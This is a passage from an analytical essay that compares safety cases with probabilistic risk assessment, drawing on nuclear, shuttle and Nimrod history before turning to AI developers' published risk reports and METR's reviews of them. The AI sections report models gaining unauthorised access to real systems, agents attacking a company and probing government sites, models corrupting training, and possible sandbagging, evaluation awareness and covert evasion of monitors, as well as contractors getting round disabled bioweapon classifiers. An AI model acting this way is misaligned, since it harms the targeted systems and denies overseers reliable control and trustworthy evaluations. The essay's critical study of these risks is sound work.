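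Nobody has good evidence on whether the money and effort spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, found little serious research on the question. They work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the method, so they have no obvious reason to play down its successes.

The main study of safety cases' effectiveness, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, drew on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Buhl and colleagues cite it as showing that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. Habli and his co-authors point out that the literature it covered contained very little systematic experimental work, and that the interviews are self-reports. They describe accounts of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Practitioners can also report success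 before an accident exposes flaws in their safety case, as the Nimrod's project team presumably would have in 2005.

Better studies would be hard to run. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and few would pay to assess the same system twice to compare methods. Projects also differ so much that comparing two of them reveals little about the method each used. The York researchers propose studying how safety cases change engineers' behaviour, for instance whether writing one helps people understand their system better, and testing that explanation against less favourable ones. A safety case always costs money that may come from other safety work.

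Evidence is also lacking for most other safety activities, including the prescriptive rules that safety cases often replace, so its absence is not a reason to prefer the alternatives. It does weaken the common argument that AI should use safety cases because other industries do. Widespread use shows that regulators and engineers accept a method, but doesn't show that the method prevents accidents.

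### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

Engineers tried to calculate the chance of a reactor disaster long before the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. In 1953, the director of statistics at General Electric's Hanford site, which made plutonium for the US government, proposed breaking a disaster into a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each, and combining the results. Eight months later, the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), the staff struggled to imagine every path to failure, and the statisticians and engineers lacked each other's expertise.

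By 1972 engineers had fault trees, better computers and more operating data. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, led a team of more than 50 people who spent three years on the Reactor Safety Study. They put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

In 1977 the NRC asked seven experts with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and the study a conscientious, pioneering effort, but they could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had often used regulators' cautious assumptions and had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as operators did during the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry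 plant. Both choices would make the estimates too high. But the study also treated common-cause failures poorly and might have missed some scenarios, which would make the estimates too low.

The reviewers were sure that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, the difficulty of quantifying shared causes of failure, and statistical methods that were wrong in places. They were also unconvinced by the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

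The width of the bounds matters as much as the central estimate. If an estimate of one in 20,000 could be wrong by a factor of five, the true figure is at worst one in 4,000. If it could be wrong by a factor of 50, the true figure might be as high as one in 400, which would mean about one meltdown a year across the world's several hundred reactors.

Defenders of the study disputed the size of the problem more than its existence. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, and at most about four times too low, and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), which compared the predictions with operating experience, reported the electricity industry's view that the bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly". Lewis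 said in a television interview (The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, *Nuclear Reactors*) that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

The reviewers also found the study so hard to follow that outsiders could not trace a calculation through it. Its authors had ignored or evaded some good criticisms, according to a summary by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Most politicians and members of the public read only the study's executive summary, which said too little about the uncertainties. In January 1979 the commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate.

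### Three Mile Island

The study had found that *transients* (disturbances to normal operation, such as a loss of feedwater), small coolant leaks, and human error contributed a lot to the risk. Lewis and colleagues also complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding, but that complaint attracted less notice.

On 28 March 1979, about six months after their report, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, and coolant escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. About half of the core melted. The accident combined a transient, a small leak and human error.

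This was a limited success for the ranking of risks. The categories are broad, so many accidents would have fitted them, and Rasmussen's team had analysed two reactors of other designs and had not predicted this particular sequence at this plant. Still, a regulator who had acted on the ranking would have spent more effort on small leaks and on training operators to recognise them. That would have been worthwhile even if the figure of one in 20,000 was badly wrong, which supports Apostolakis's view that the ranking is worth more than the number. The episode also shows that a correct ranking is useful only if somebody acts on it, and the NRC did not issue a formal policy endorsing probabilistic risk assessment until 1995.

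### Two losses in 135 shuttle flights

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. He reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight at about one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000. Feynman observed that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

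NASA flew 135 shuttle missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, or about one loss in 68 flights.

| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of at least two losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.00135 | About one in a million |

The record fits the engineers' estimate well and all but rules out the managers'. The managers' error is poor evidence against probabilistic risk assessment, because they had not carried one out. NASA had largely abandoned the method after discouraging early results. Feynman found that officials instead treated earlier successful flights as evidence of safety, even when seals had come back damaged, and gradually relaxed their standards for what was fit to fly. The Nimrod's reviewers reasoned in much the same way.

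NASA later applied probabilistic risk assessment to the shuttle. Near the end of the programme, its analysts put the risk at about one in 90 per flight and estimated that it had been about one in ten for the early flights. Those figures are far more believable than one in 100,000, but the analysts knew about both accidents when they made the estimates.

### Counting melted cores after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the grid, and its emergency generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the site, which the operator had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. The water disabled nearly all the generators, along with much of the switchgear and many of the batteries, and three reactor cores melted. An analyst who assumed that the generators would fail independently would have thought it almost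 impossible to lose so many at once. Assessing each reactor separately would also have missed the risk that one wave could damage several of them.

By then, the world's power reactors had operated for about 14,500 years in total. How that record compares with predictions depends on what one counts:

| What counts as an event | Events | Average interval in reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Each melted core at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 5 | 2,900 |
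| Each separate accident | 3 | 4,800 |
| Each separate accident except Chernobyl | 2 | About 7,000 |
| The five cores, plus partial melts at Fermi 1 (1966) and Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 1,800 |

People who leave out Chernobyl argue that it is no guide to other reactors because its Soviet design had flaws that no Western regulator would have accepted. That argument carries some weight when predicting accidents at American plants. But excluding every accident whose cause engineers have since understood will always produce a good record. All five melted cores should be counted when measuring how many reactors melt, but a statistical test that assumes independent events should not count them separately, because one tsunami caused three of the meltdowns.

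There have been three separate accidents. If every reactor had the Reactor Safety Study's risk of one in 20,000 per year, the expected number would be about 0.7, and the chance of three or more would be about 4 percent. At the American benchmark of one in 10,000, that chance is about 18 percent. At one in 100,000, which many newer assessments report, it is about one in 2,000.

The record is therefore compatible with the benchmark, fits the 1975 estimate poorly, and is hard to reconcile with an average risk of one in 100,000 across the world's reactors. It does not refute an assessment of any single plant, which may be much safer than average. The average is also uncertain because there were only three events, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one accident in 1,700 reactor-years to one in 23,000. In a footnote to the 1978 review, Frank von Hippel, a member of Lewis's group,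 had already doubted that the method could show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience.

### Several teams, one plant

Risk assessment can also be tested without waiting for accidents, by having several competent teams assess the same plant. Their answers should be close. In the European ASSURANCE project, which finished in the early 2000s, seven teams separately assessed one ammonia storage plant. Their estimates of how often the same release would occur differed by orders of magnitude. In an earlier European exercise, eleven teams assessed another ammonia plant, and their results also varied widely.

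If two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of more than 30. Even if the teams had agreed, they could all have been wrong, since they might have used the same faulty data. A manager who commissions a single assessment sees only one estimate and cannot tell what another team would have found.

The spread matters less when a single team compares its own estimates, because many of the uncertainties tend to cancel. HSE relied on this when it compared offshore risks before and after safety work. The uncertainties do not cancel when someone compares two platforms assessed by different analysts, or compares one platform with a fixed limit.

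### Which failures do the methods share?

Neither method protects against a scenario that the analysts dismiss. Fukushima's operator underestimated the tsunami, and the team that wrote the Nimrod safety case listed the fire but called it tolerable. The Nimrod team misjudged a probability, which could as easily have happened in a risk assessment. Searching harder for hazards would not have corrected that mistake, because the team had already listed the fire.

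Several reviewers can fail from the same cause, just as several generators can. BAE, the Ministry of Defence team and QinetiQ all believed the aircraft was safe anyway, and each relied on the others to have done the work properly, so they were not the three independent layers of checking they appeared to be. By contrast, the Reactor Safety Study's peer review was weak because the reviewers could not follow the calculations.

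False precision mainly affects probabilistic risk assessment. Overly narrow error bounds and hidden differences between teams' answers do harm because people compare the result with a limit. A safety case that claims only "acceptable" risk avoids this problem but is harder to disprove. Two accidents were enough to discredit the shuttle managers' figure, but a single accident does not contradict a claim that the risk was acceptable, since an acceptable risk can still lead to an accident.

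Safety cases are more prone to confirmation bias than probabilistic risk assessments. The engineer Nancy Leveson warns of this bias because the writer of a safety case starts from the claim that the system is safe and looks for support. In a probabilistic risk assessment, an analyst drawing a fault tree starts from the accident and looks for ways to cause it. This reduces bias in the search for scenarios more than in the figures, because an analyst who wants a reassuring total can still choose optimistic failure rates.

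## What have AI developers' published risk arguments shown?

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published reports with its arguments about the risk from its own models while those models are still in use. By contrast, outsiders learned what was in the Nimrod safety case only after 14 people had died. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, sometimes with access to confidential evidence.

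### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic had promised that once a model passed a certain capability threshold, it would write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models pursuing goals their developer did not intend and explaining how the company had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. No model had passed the threshold by 2025, but Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe a trial run in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They examined *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not completely negligible.

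The developer called the document a risk report instead of a safety case because it described the level of risk the developer saw, without claiming to meet a level fixed in advance. A reader could therefore accept the whole argument and still not know whether the risk was acceptable. The project took six months and needed information from hundreds of people, according to Bowman's talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025).

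The argument had three general claims:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of work without human help.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic (2025) thought this evidence gave strong reassurance about harm that would take a long series of reliable steps, but less about harm from a single action. For example, a hypothetical model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would complete a 30-step task only about 4 percent of the time, but a one-step task 90 percent of the time. Anthropic therefore supplemented its general claims by separately examining nine pathways to catastrophe, including interference with safety research and with decisions in major governments.

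METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on an unredacted copy, internal documents and interviews with staff. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion and its verdict on each pathway, but only "mostly" agreed with its claims about concealment and goals. It mainly objected that a model might not need to write out simple reasoning about a bad goal, so Anthropic could be overconfident about what its monitors would catch. It also disagreed with Anthropic that the ease of jailbreaking Opus 4 was a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans, because it thought the two were almost unrelated.

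METR also found it hard to tell which evidence Anthropic's conclusion depended on, and wanted Anthropic to identify the results that would have changed that conclusion. A claims tree like those used in safety cases would have shown more clearly which evidence mattered.

The review improved the report. An earlier version listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new.

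### Two verdicts on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic published Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, followed by a report on the company as a whole. The company-wide document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), rated four kinds of catastrophic risk:

| Risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously | Very low |
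| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic also distinguished the *marginal* risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models from the *absolute* risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A company's marginal risk can be very low simply because its competitors' models are just as dangerous.

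METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and accepted its conclusion, but thought several subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments. METR disagreed most with the alignment assessment, because evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so it could have missed more. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

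METR was harsher about automated research. Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research came chiefly from a survey of 16 staff. METR criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and pointed to its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if all 16 had said that the model could not do the work, as many as one in six of their colleagues might have disagreed. (That is the 95 percent upper bound if the 16 were a random sample.)

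METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating research in any key field. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had no remaining complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, given the corrections it expected the company to make. METR still objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it.

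In both reviews, METR drew on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic released the model. METR's verdicts are therefore better evidence that the risk was very low than that Anthropic had good enough reasons to think so at the time.

The automated-research review also came late. METR examined the February report as it stood on 27 April. By then, Anthropic had published its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, which rated the risk very low but higher than for previous models. METR noted that neither the February argument nor its review applied to the newer model.

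### How the August argument divides the risk

Anthropic published its second company-wide report on 14 August 2026. It covered the period up to 15 July and concentrated on Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that the company used only internally. The section on sabotage now had the title "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". Anthropic no longer listed general reasons for reassurance. It began with the total harm to be expected from misaligned models after all safeguards and divided that total into parts:

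$$H = H_{\text{covered}} + H_{\text{other}} + H_{\text{engineered}}$$

$H_{\text{covered}}$ is harm through eight listed pathways, $H_{\text{other}}$ is harm through any other route, and $H_{\text{engineered}}$ is harm from misalignment that someone deliberately introduced into the model. Anthropic then divided the covered harm by the kind of misalignment that might cause it. *Known* misalignment is misalignment the company has reason to think exists. *Pervasive* misalignment appears across a wide range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing. *Context-dependent* misalignment appears only in conditions so narrow that testers could have missed them.

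For each kind $i$, the expected harm is a product of three factors:

$$H_i = P_i \times D_i \times U_i$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, $D_i$ is the harm to be expected if it does, and $U_i$ is the share of that harm that the company's safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic rated the factors in words and supported the ratings with numbered claims:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
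|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

The remaining claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (Claim 1), that the threat modelling is sufficient (Claim 7), and that the risk from engineered misalignment is low (Claim 8).

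This is close to a probabilistic risk assessment with words in place of numbers. It is easier to criticise than the pilot because a reader can see which claim supports which factor. For example, if "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means a 60 percent chance, safeguards would reduce the harm from pervasive misalignment by only a little more than half. Nearly all the reassurance would then have to come from Claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

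But the ratings are words, which cannot be multiplied, so nobody can check whether the factor ratings produce the overall rating. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim critique by the newsletter writer thezvi, also points out that the formulas are true by definition. All the evidence therefore has to come from the claims.

### If the models could hide more than Anthropic thinks

Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities for undermining oversight, is not in the table, but several ratings depend on it. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely partly because it has found none in earlier models or in its alignment assessments. It also expects to catch a misaligned model because causing a catastrophe would probably take several attempts, and monitoring would detect at least one of them. Both arguments are weaker if a model can hide what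 it is doing. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did.

Claim 1 is therefore a possible common cause of failure, like the fuel tank shared by two backup generators. Suppose that if Claim 1 is true, the probability of pervasive misalignment is one in 1,000 and safeguards would miss 30 percent of the harm. If it is false, the probability is 3 percent and safeguards would miss 90 percent (all invented figures). The expected harm is 90 times as high in the second case. Someone who is 90 percent sure of Claim 1 should expect

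$$0.9 \times 0.0003 + 0.1 \times 0.027 \approx 0.003$$

of the full harm, about ten times as much as someone who takes the claim for granted. Around nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false.

The argument about repeated attempts also assumes that the chance of catching each attempt is independent of the others. If monitors had an independent 30 percent chance of catching each of ten attempts, they would catch at least one about 97 percent of the time. If the attempts shared a blind spot, so that monitors caught either all ten or none, the chance would still be 30 percent. thezvi adds that staff would also have to recognise a dangerous attempt, which could be difficult when they already tolerate some minor misbehaviour.

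Anthropic's main evidence for Claim 1 is that its models perform badly on its tests of these abilities. This is an inability argument, so sandbagging and evaluation awareness could undermine it. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its assessment, that its models may have stronger covert capabilities and may be more aware of being evaluated than it believes.

If developers don't check what a model has done, they can miss misbehaviour even when the model hides nothing. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. thezvi objects that the company began this search only after events at OpenAI prompted it, which is a poor sign for an argument that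 relies on Anthropic noticing problems.

The search was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company discovered it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. METR's confidence in that model was based partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. The January incident shows that a lack of *reported* incidents was weaker evidence than it seemed, although it does not contradict the record of public use, because it occurred during a test with safeguards switched off.

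Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search, but finding all four known incidents does not show that the method would find every incident. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Because Claude did the review, anyone who doubted Claim 1 would also have a reason to doubt the result.

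### Are eight pathways enough?

Anthropic needs Claim 7 to get from the harm it analysed to the total harm. It analysed eight pathways, including undermining safety research, tampering with the training of future models, escaping the company's control, and interfering with other AI developers or governments. Its argument that the list is sufficient is essentially that it thought carefully and could not find another pathway that mattered.

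The definition of the threat also affects how complete the list is. In February, Anthropic's definition included harm from "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". By August, according to thezvi, it excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes. thezvi considers the later definition too narrow because most of the harm in a serious incident at OpenAI that summer was incidental. OpenAI's models had corrupted part of its training process as a side effect of pursuing other aims.

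thezvi also compares the list to the questions on an exam. If a student prepares for eight particular questions and then answers them well, the result says little about how the student would handle a ninth. Anthropic wrote its list and then designed its defences with the list in mind, so good defences against those pathways are weak evidence about a pathway that nobody anticipated.

Anthropic can reasonably reply that many unforeseen pathways would still require a model to do something that monitoring could detect. That reply depends on how much the monitoring covers and on Claim 1.

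The summer's incidents are also relevant to Claim 2, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems the company had already described: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic had not completed an alignment assessment of that incident by 9 September, almost four weeks after publishing the report.

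### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It chose the higher rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

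This is the right kind of adjustment for an argument that might be flawed, but readers cannot tell how large it was because neither rating is numerical. The risk could have doubled or risen a hundredfold. The decision was also "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior staff on both sides, and they had no obvious way to settle such a dispute using verbal ratings.

The ratings may have been inconsistent from the start. thezvi notes that Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The overall risk includes that risk, so it cannot be smaller. Read literally, Claim 8 would have ruled out an overall rating of "very low" even without the incidents.

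### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

Anthropic also raised one of its February ratings retrospectively. It uses *classifiers*, programs that check conversations as they happen, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, but many vendors' screening was too weak to stop even the less capable of the attackers Anthropic worries about.

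According to The Next Web, a setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking. The same setting turned off the logging, which was supposed to be a second layer of protection, so reviewers received no record of suspicious conversations.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
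|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | No figure given |
| Contractors' deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other contractor conversations | 62 | All |

The staff found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

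That seems plausible, but even with nothing concerning in 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, there could still be up to about 35 concerning ones among the rest, at 95 percent confidence. The conclusion also depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the dangerous conversations.

The consequences for the February report are more serious because Anthropic had supported its rating with bug bounties and red-teaming, which measure how hard the classifiers are to beat when they are running. This testing could not have revealed a route on which the classifiers were not running. The Next Web reports that the company now says it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and that it has raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". The company also thinks similar problems are more likely to exist than it had assumed.

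This failure of completeness occurred inside Anthropic's own systems, and the gap could have been found without understanding how a neural network works. Anthropic learned of a second problem on the same platforms only through an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic closed that route the day it found out.

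### Changing tests and thresholds

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of automated research than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. The company estimated that this had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Reporting the speed-up partly answers METR's objection that AI could accelerate research long before it automated all of it.

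Anthropic had also rewritten its threshold for new types of biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web, the old threshold applied to AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and the new one applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give those attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Such models probably would not have been clearly below the old one.

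A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, since an early version may measure the wrong thing. But if it revises the threshold just as its models approach it, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has corrected a mistake or avoided an inconvenient result. thezvi expects AI companies to respond sensibly to obvious dangers, but no longer expects them to follow their thresholds literally.

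### Who checked the August report?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, could have requested an external review of the whole report but had not done so when it appeared. Anthropic did ask Mythos 5 to review the misalignment section, and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. After 24 minutes, the model called the section candid and largely faithful to what the company knew. The Next Web lists three criticisms that it also made:

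- One part was more reassuring than the full record supported.
- A system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a summary.

Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair but did not rewrite the section. The criticisms are useful because people can check them against the record. The praise is much less useful because Mythos 5 is one of the two models the section assesses, and its approval would be worthless if it had the covert capabilities that Claim 1 rules out.

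METR also reviewed the misalignment section. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. For the pilot a year earlier, METR's reviewers had interviewed staff and requested further evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the new review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Readers can trust that arrangement only because METR disclosed it, and if Anthropic had vetoed the review, there would have been no public record of it. METR expects different terms in future.

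### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI adopted the language of safety cases after incidents involving its own models. In July 2026 it halted development of its models after its agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI company. On 25 September it disclosed that other agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer, and within hours it paused training again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to need more pauses.

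Three days after that disclosure, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines for deciding whether a training run should go ahead. The document proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

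The procedure has several steps, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines:

1. The team responsible for the run writes the safety case. It covers how training discourages misaligned behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the model during training.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
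3. Senior leaders review both documents. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

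The dissent resembles the counter-case in Assurance 2.0. The automatic pause takes effect when people fail to act, so a busy or reluctant team cannot continue a run just by ignoring a warning. OpenAI will reportedly consider how senior leaders handle safety in their performance reviews and publish the findings of its investigations into serious incidents.

Reviewing the case before and during training also partly meets the York researchers' complaint that AI safety cases come too late. But everyone with a veto works for the company and is under the same commercial pressure to continue. The guidelines give access to internal oversight bodies and auditors, who could counter that pressure if they had the power to stop a run. OpenAI was still putting the procedure into practice when it published the guidelines, so they are evidence of what the company intends, but not of how well the procedure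 works.

### Google DeepMind's reviews before release

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a "critical capability level", at which the model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The revision extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach certain levels of ability in AI research. Internal use matters because a model can affect its developer's research before anyone outside has access to it.

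Its researchers have also published the basis for an inability argument similar to Anthropic's Claim 1. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025) describes five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and eleven of how well it understands its own situation. The researchers argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, and the models they tested showed no concerning level of either ability. That result supports a safety case for those models, but a developer would have to repeat the tests for each more capable successor.

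### Should a weak argument stop development?

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises proposals to make a company halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on much as before "with a stamp of approval". Westover also objects to waiting until a deployment looks dangerous, because thieves could steal a model or the methods behind it even if the company never released it.

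OpenAI's guidelines avoid part of this objection by applying to training as well as release. The concern about auditors' judgements is harder to answer. In its review of the automated-research argument, METR found the evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic would have had to stop and gather better evidence under a rule that halted development whenever the argument was unconvincing, but the same review could have let it continue under a rule based on auditors' judgement of whether the risk was acceptable. A developer under commercial pressure would prefer the second rule, which would also give it less reason to improve its evidence.

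## How can the two methods be used together?

METR's verdict on automated research shows that an estimate can be right even if the argument for it is poor. But someone who has to act on an estimate before finding out whether it is right also needs a good argument for it. Nuclear regulators have long asked for both an estimate and an argument, and a 2025 paper works out how an AI developer might supply them.

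### An estimate inside an argument

A safety case with a numerical top-level claim, such as the limit of one in ten million per year in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, needs a risk estimate as evidence. The estimate is not enough by itself. If $R$ is the true risk, $\hat{R}$ is the estimate and $L$ is the limit, the argument has to use a step like

$$(\hat{R} < L) \land C \land D \land A \;\rightarrow\; (R < L)$$

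where $C$ means that the analysis includes every scenario that matters, $D$ that its data accurately describe this system, and $A$ that its assumptions are true or err on the side of caution. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) supplies $\hat{R}$, and the safety case has to argue for $C$, $D$ and $A$.

In the reactor example, the first estimate of core damage would meet a limit of one accident in a million years. But $A$ is false because the generators can fail from a shared cause, and the true frequency is about ten times the limit. A reviewer would find no mistake in the arithmetic, but if independence were stated as a claim, the reviewer could at least ask who services the generators.

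Murray and colleagues suggest that the scenarios and estimates from their method could support a claim that "all key hazards have been identified and estimated". The scenarios and estimates can support the claim that the developer estimated the listed hazards, but the claim that the list is complete needs separate evidence. The evidence for $C$, $D$ and $A$ must also come from outside the estimate. Arguing that the list must be complete because the total risk came out low would be circular.

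### British nuclear practice

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the safety case for a British power reactor to contain a PRA, which it calls probabilistic safety analysis. It also expects a *design basis analysis*, in which engineers assume a fault has happened and show, usually on pessimistic assumptions, that the plant can withstand it. According to ONR's *Use of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) and probabilistic insights* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, the PRA should use realistic figures, because pessimism about one scenario could make it look like the largest risk and hide the scenario that is. The PRA should also cover rarer events than the design basis analysis does, down to about one in a billion years if the consequences could be severe.

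Inspectors compare the results with upper and lower risk levels. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, these are one in 100,000 and one in ten million per year. A new plant should at least meet the upper level. Below the lower level, inspectors stop asking for improvements, but the operator still has a legal duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A plant with an estimated risk of one in 100 million would still have to fit a cheap valve that made it noticeably safer. ONR therefore does not let an operator argue that a risk is ALARP just because the number is low, but the number is evidence for a broader argument. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety report for a British reactor, cites official guidance that meeting the lower level can be "an important element of support" for that argument.

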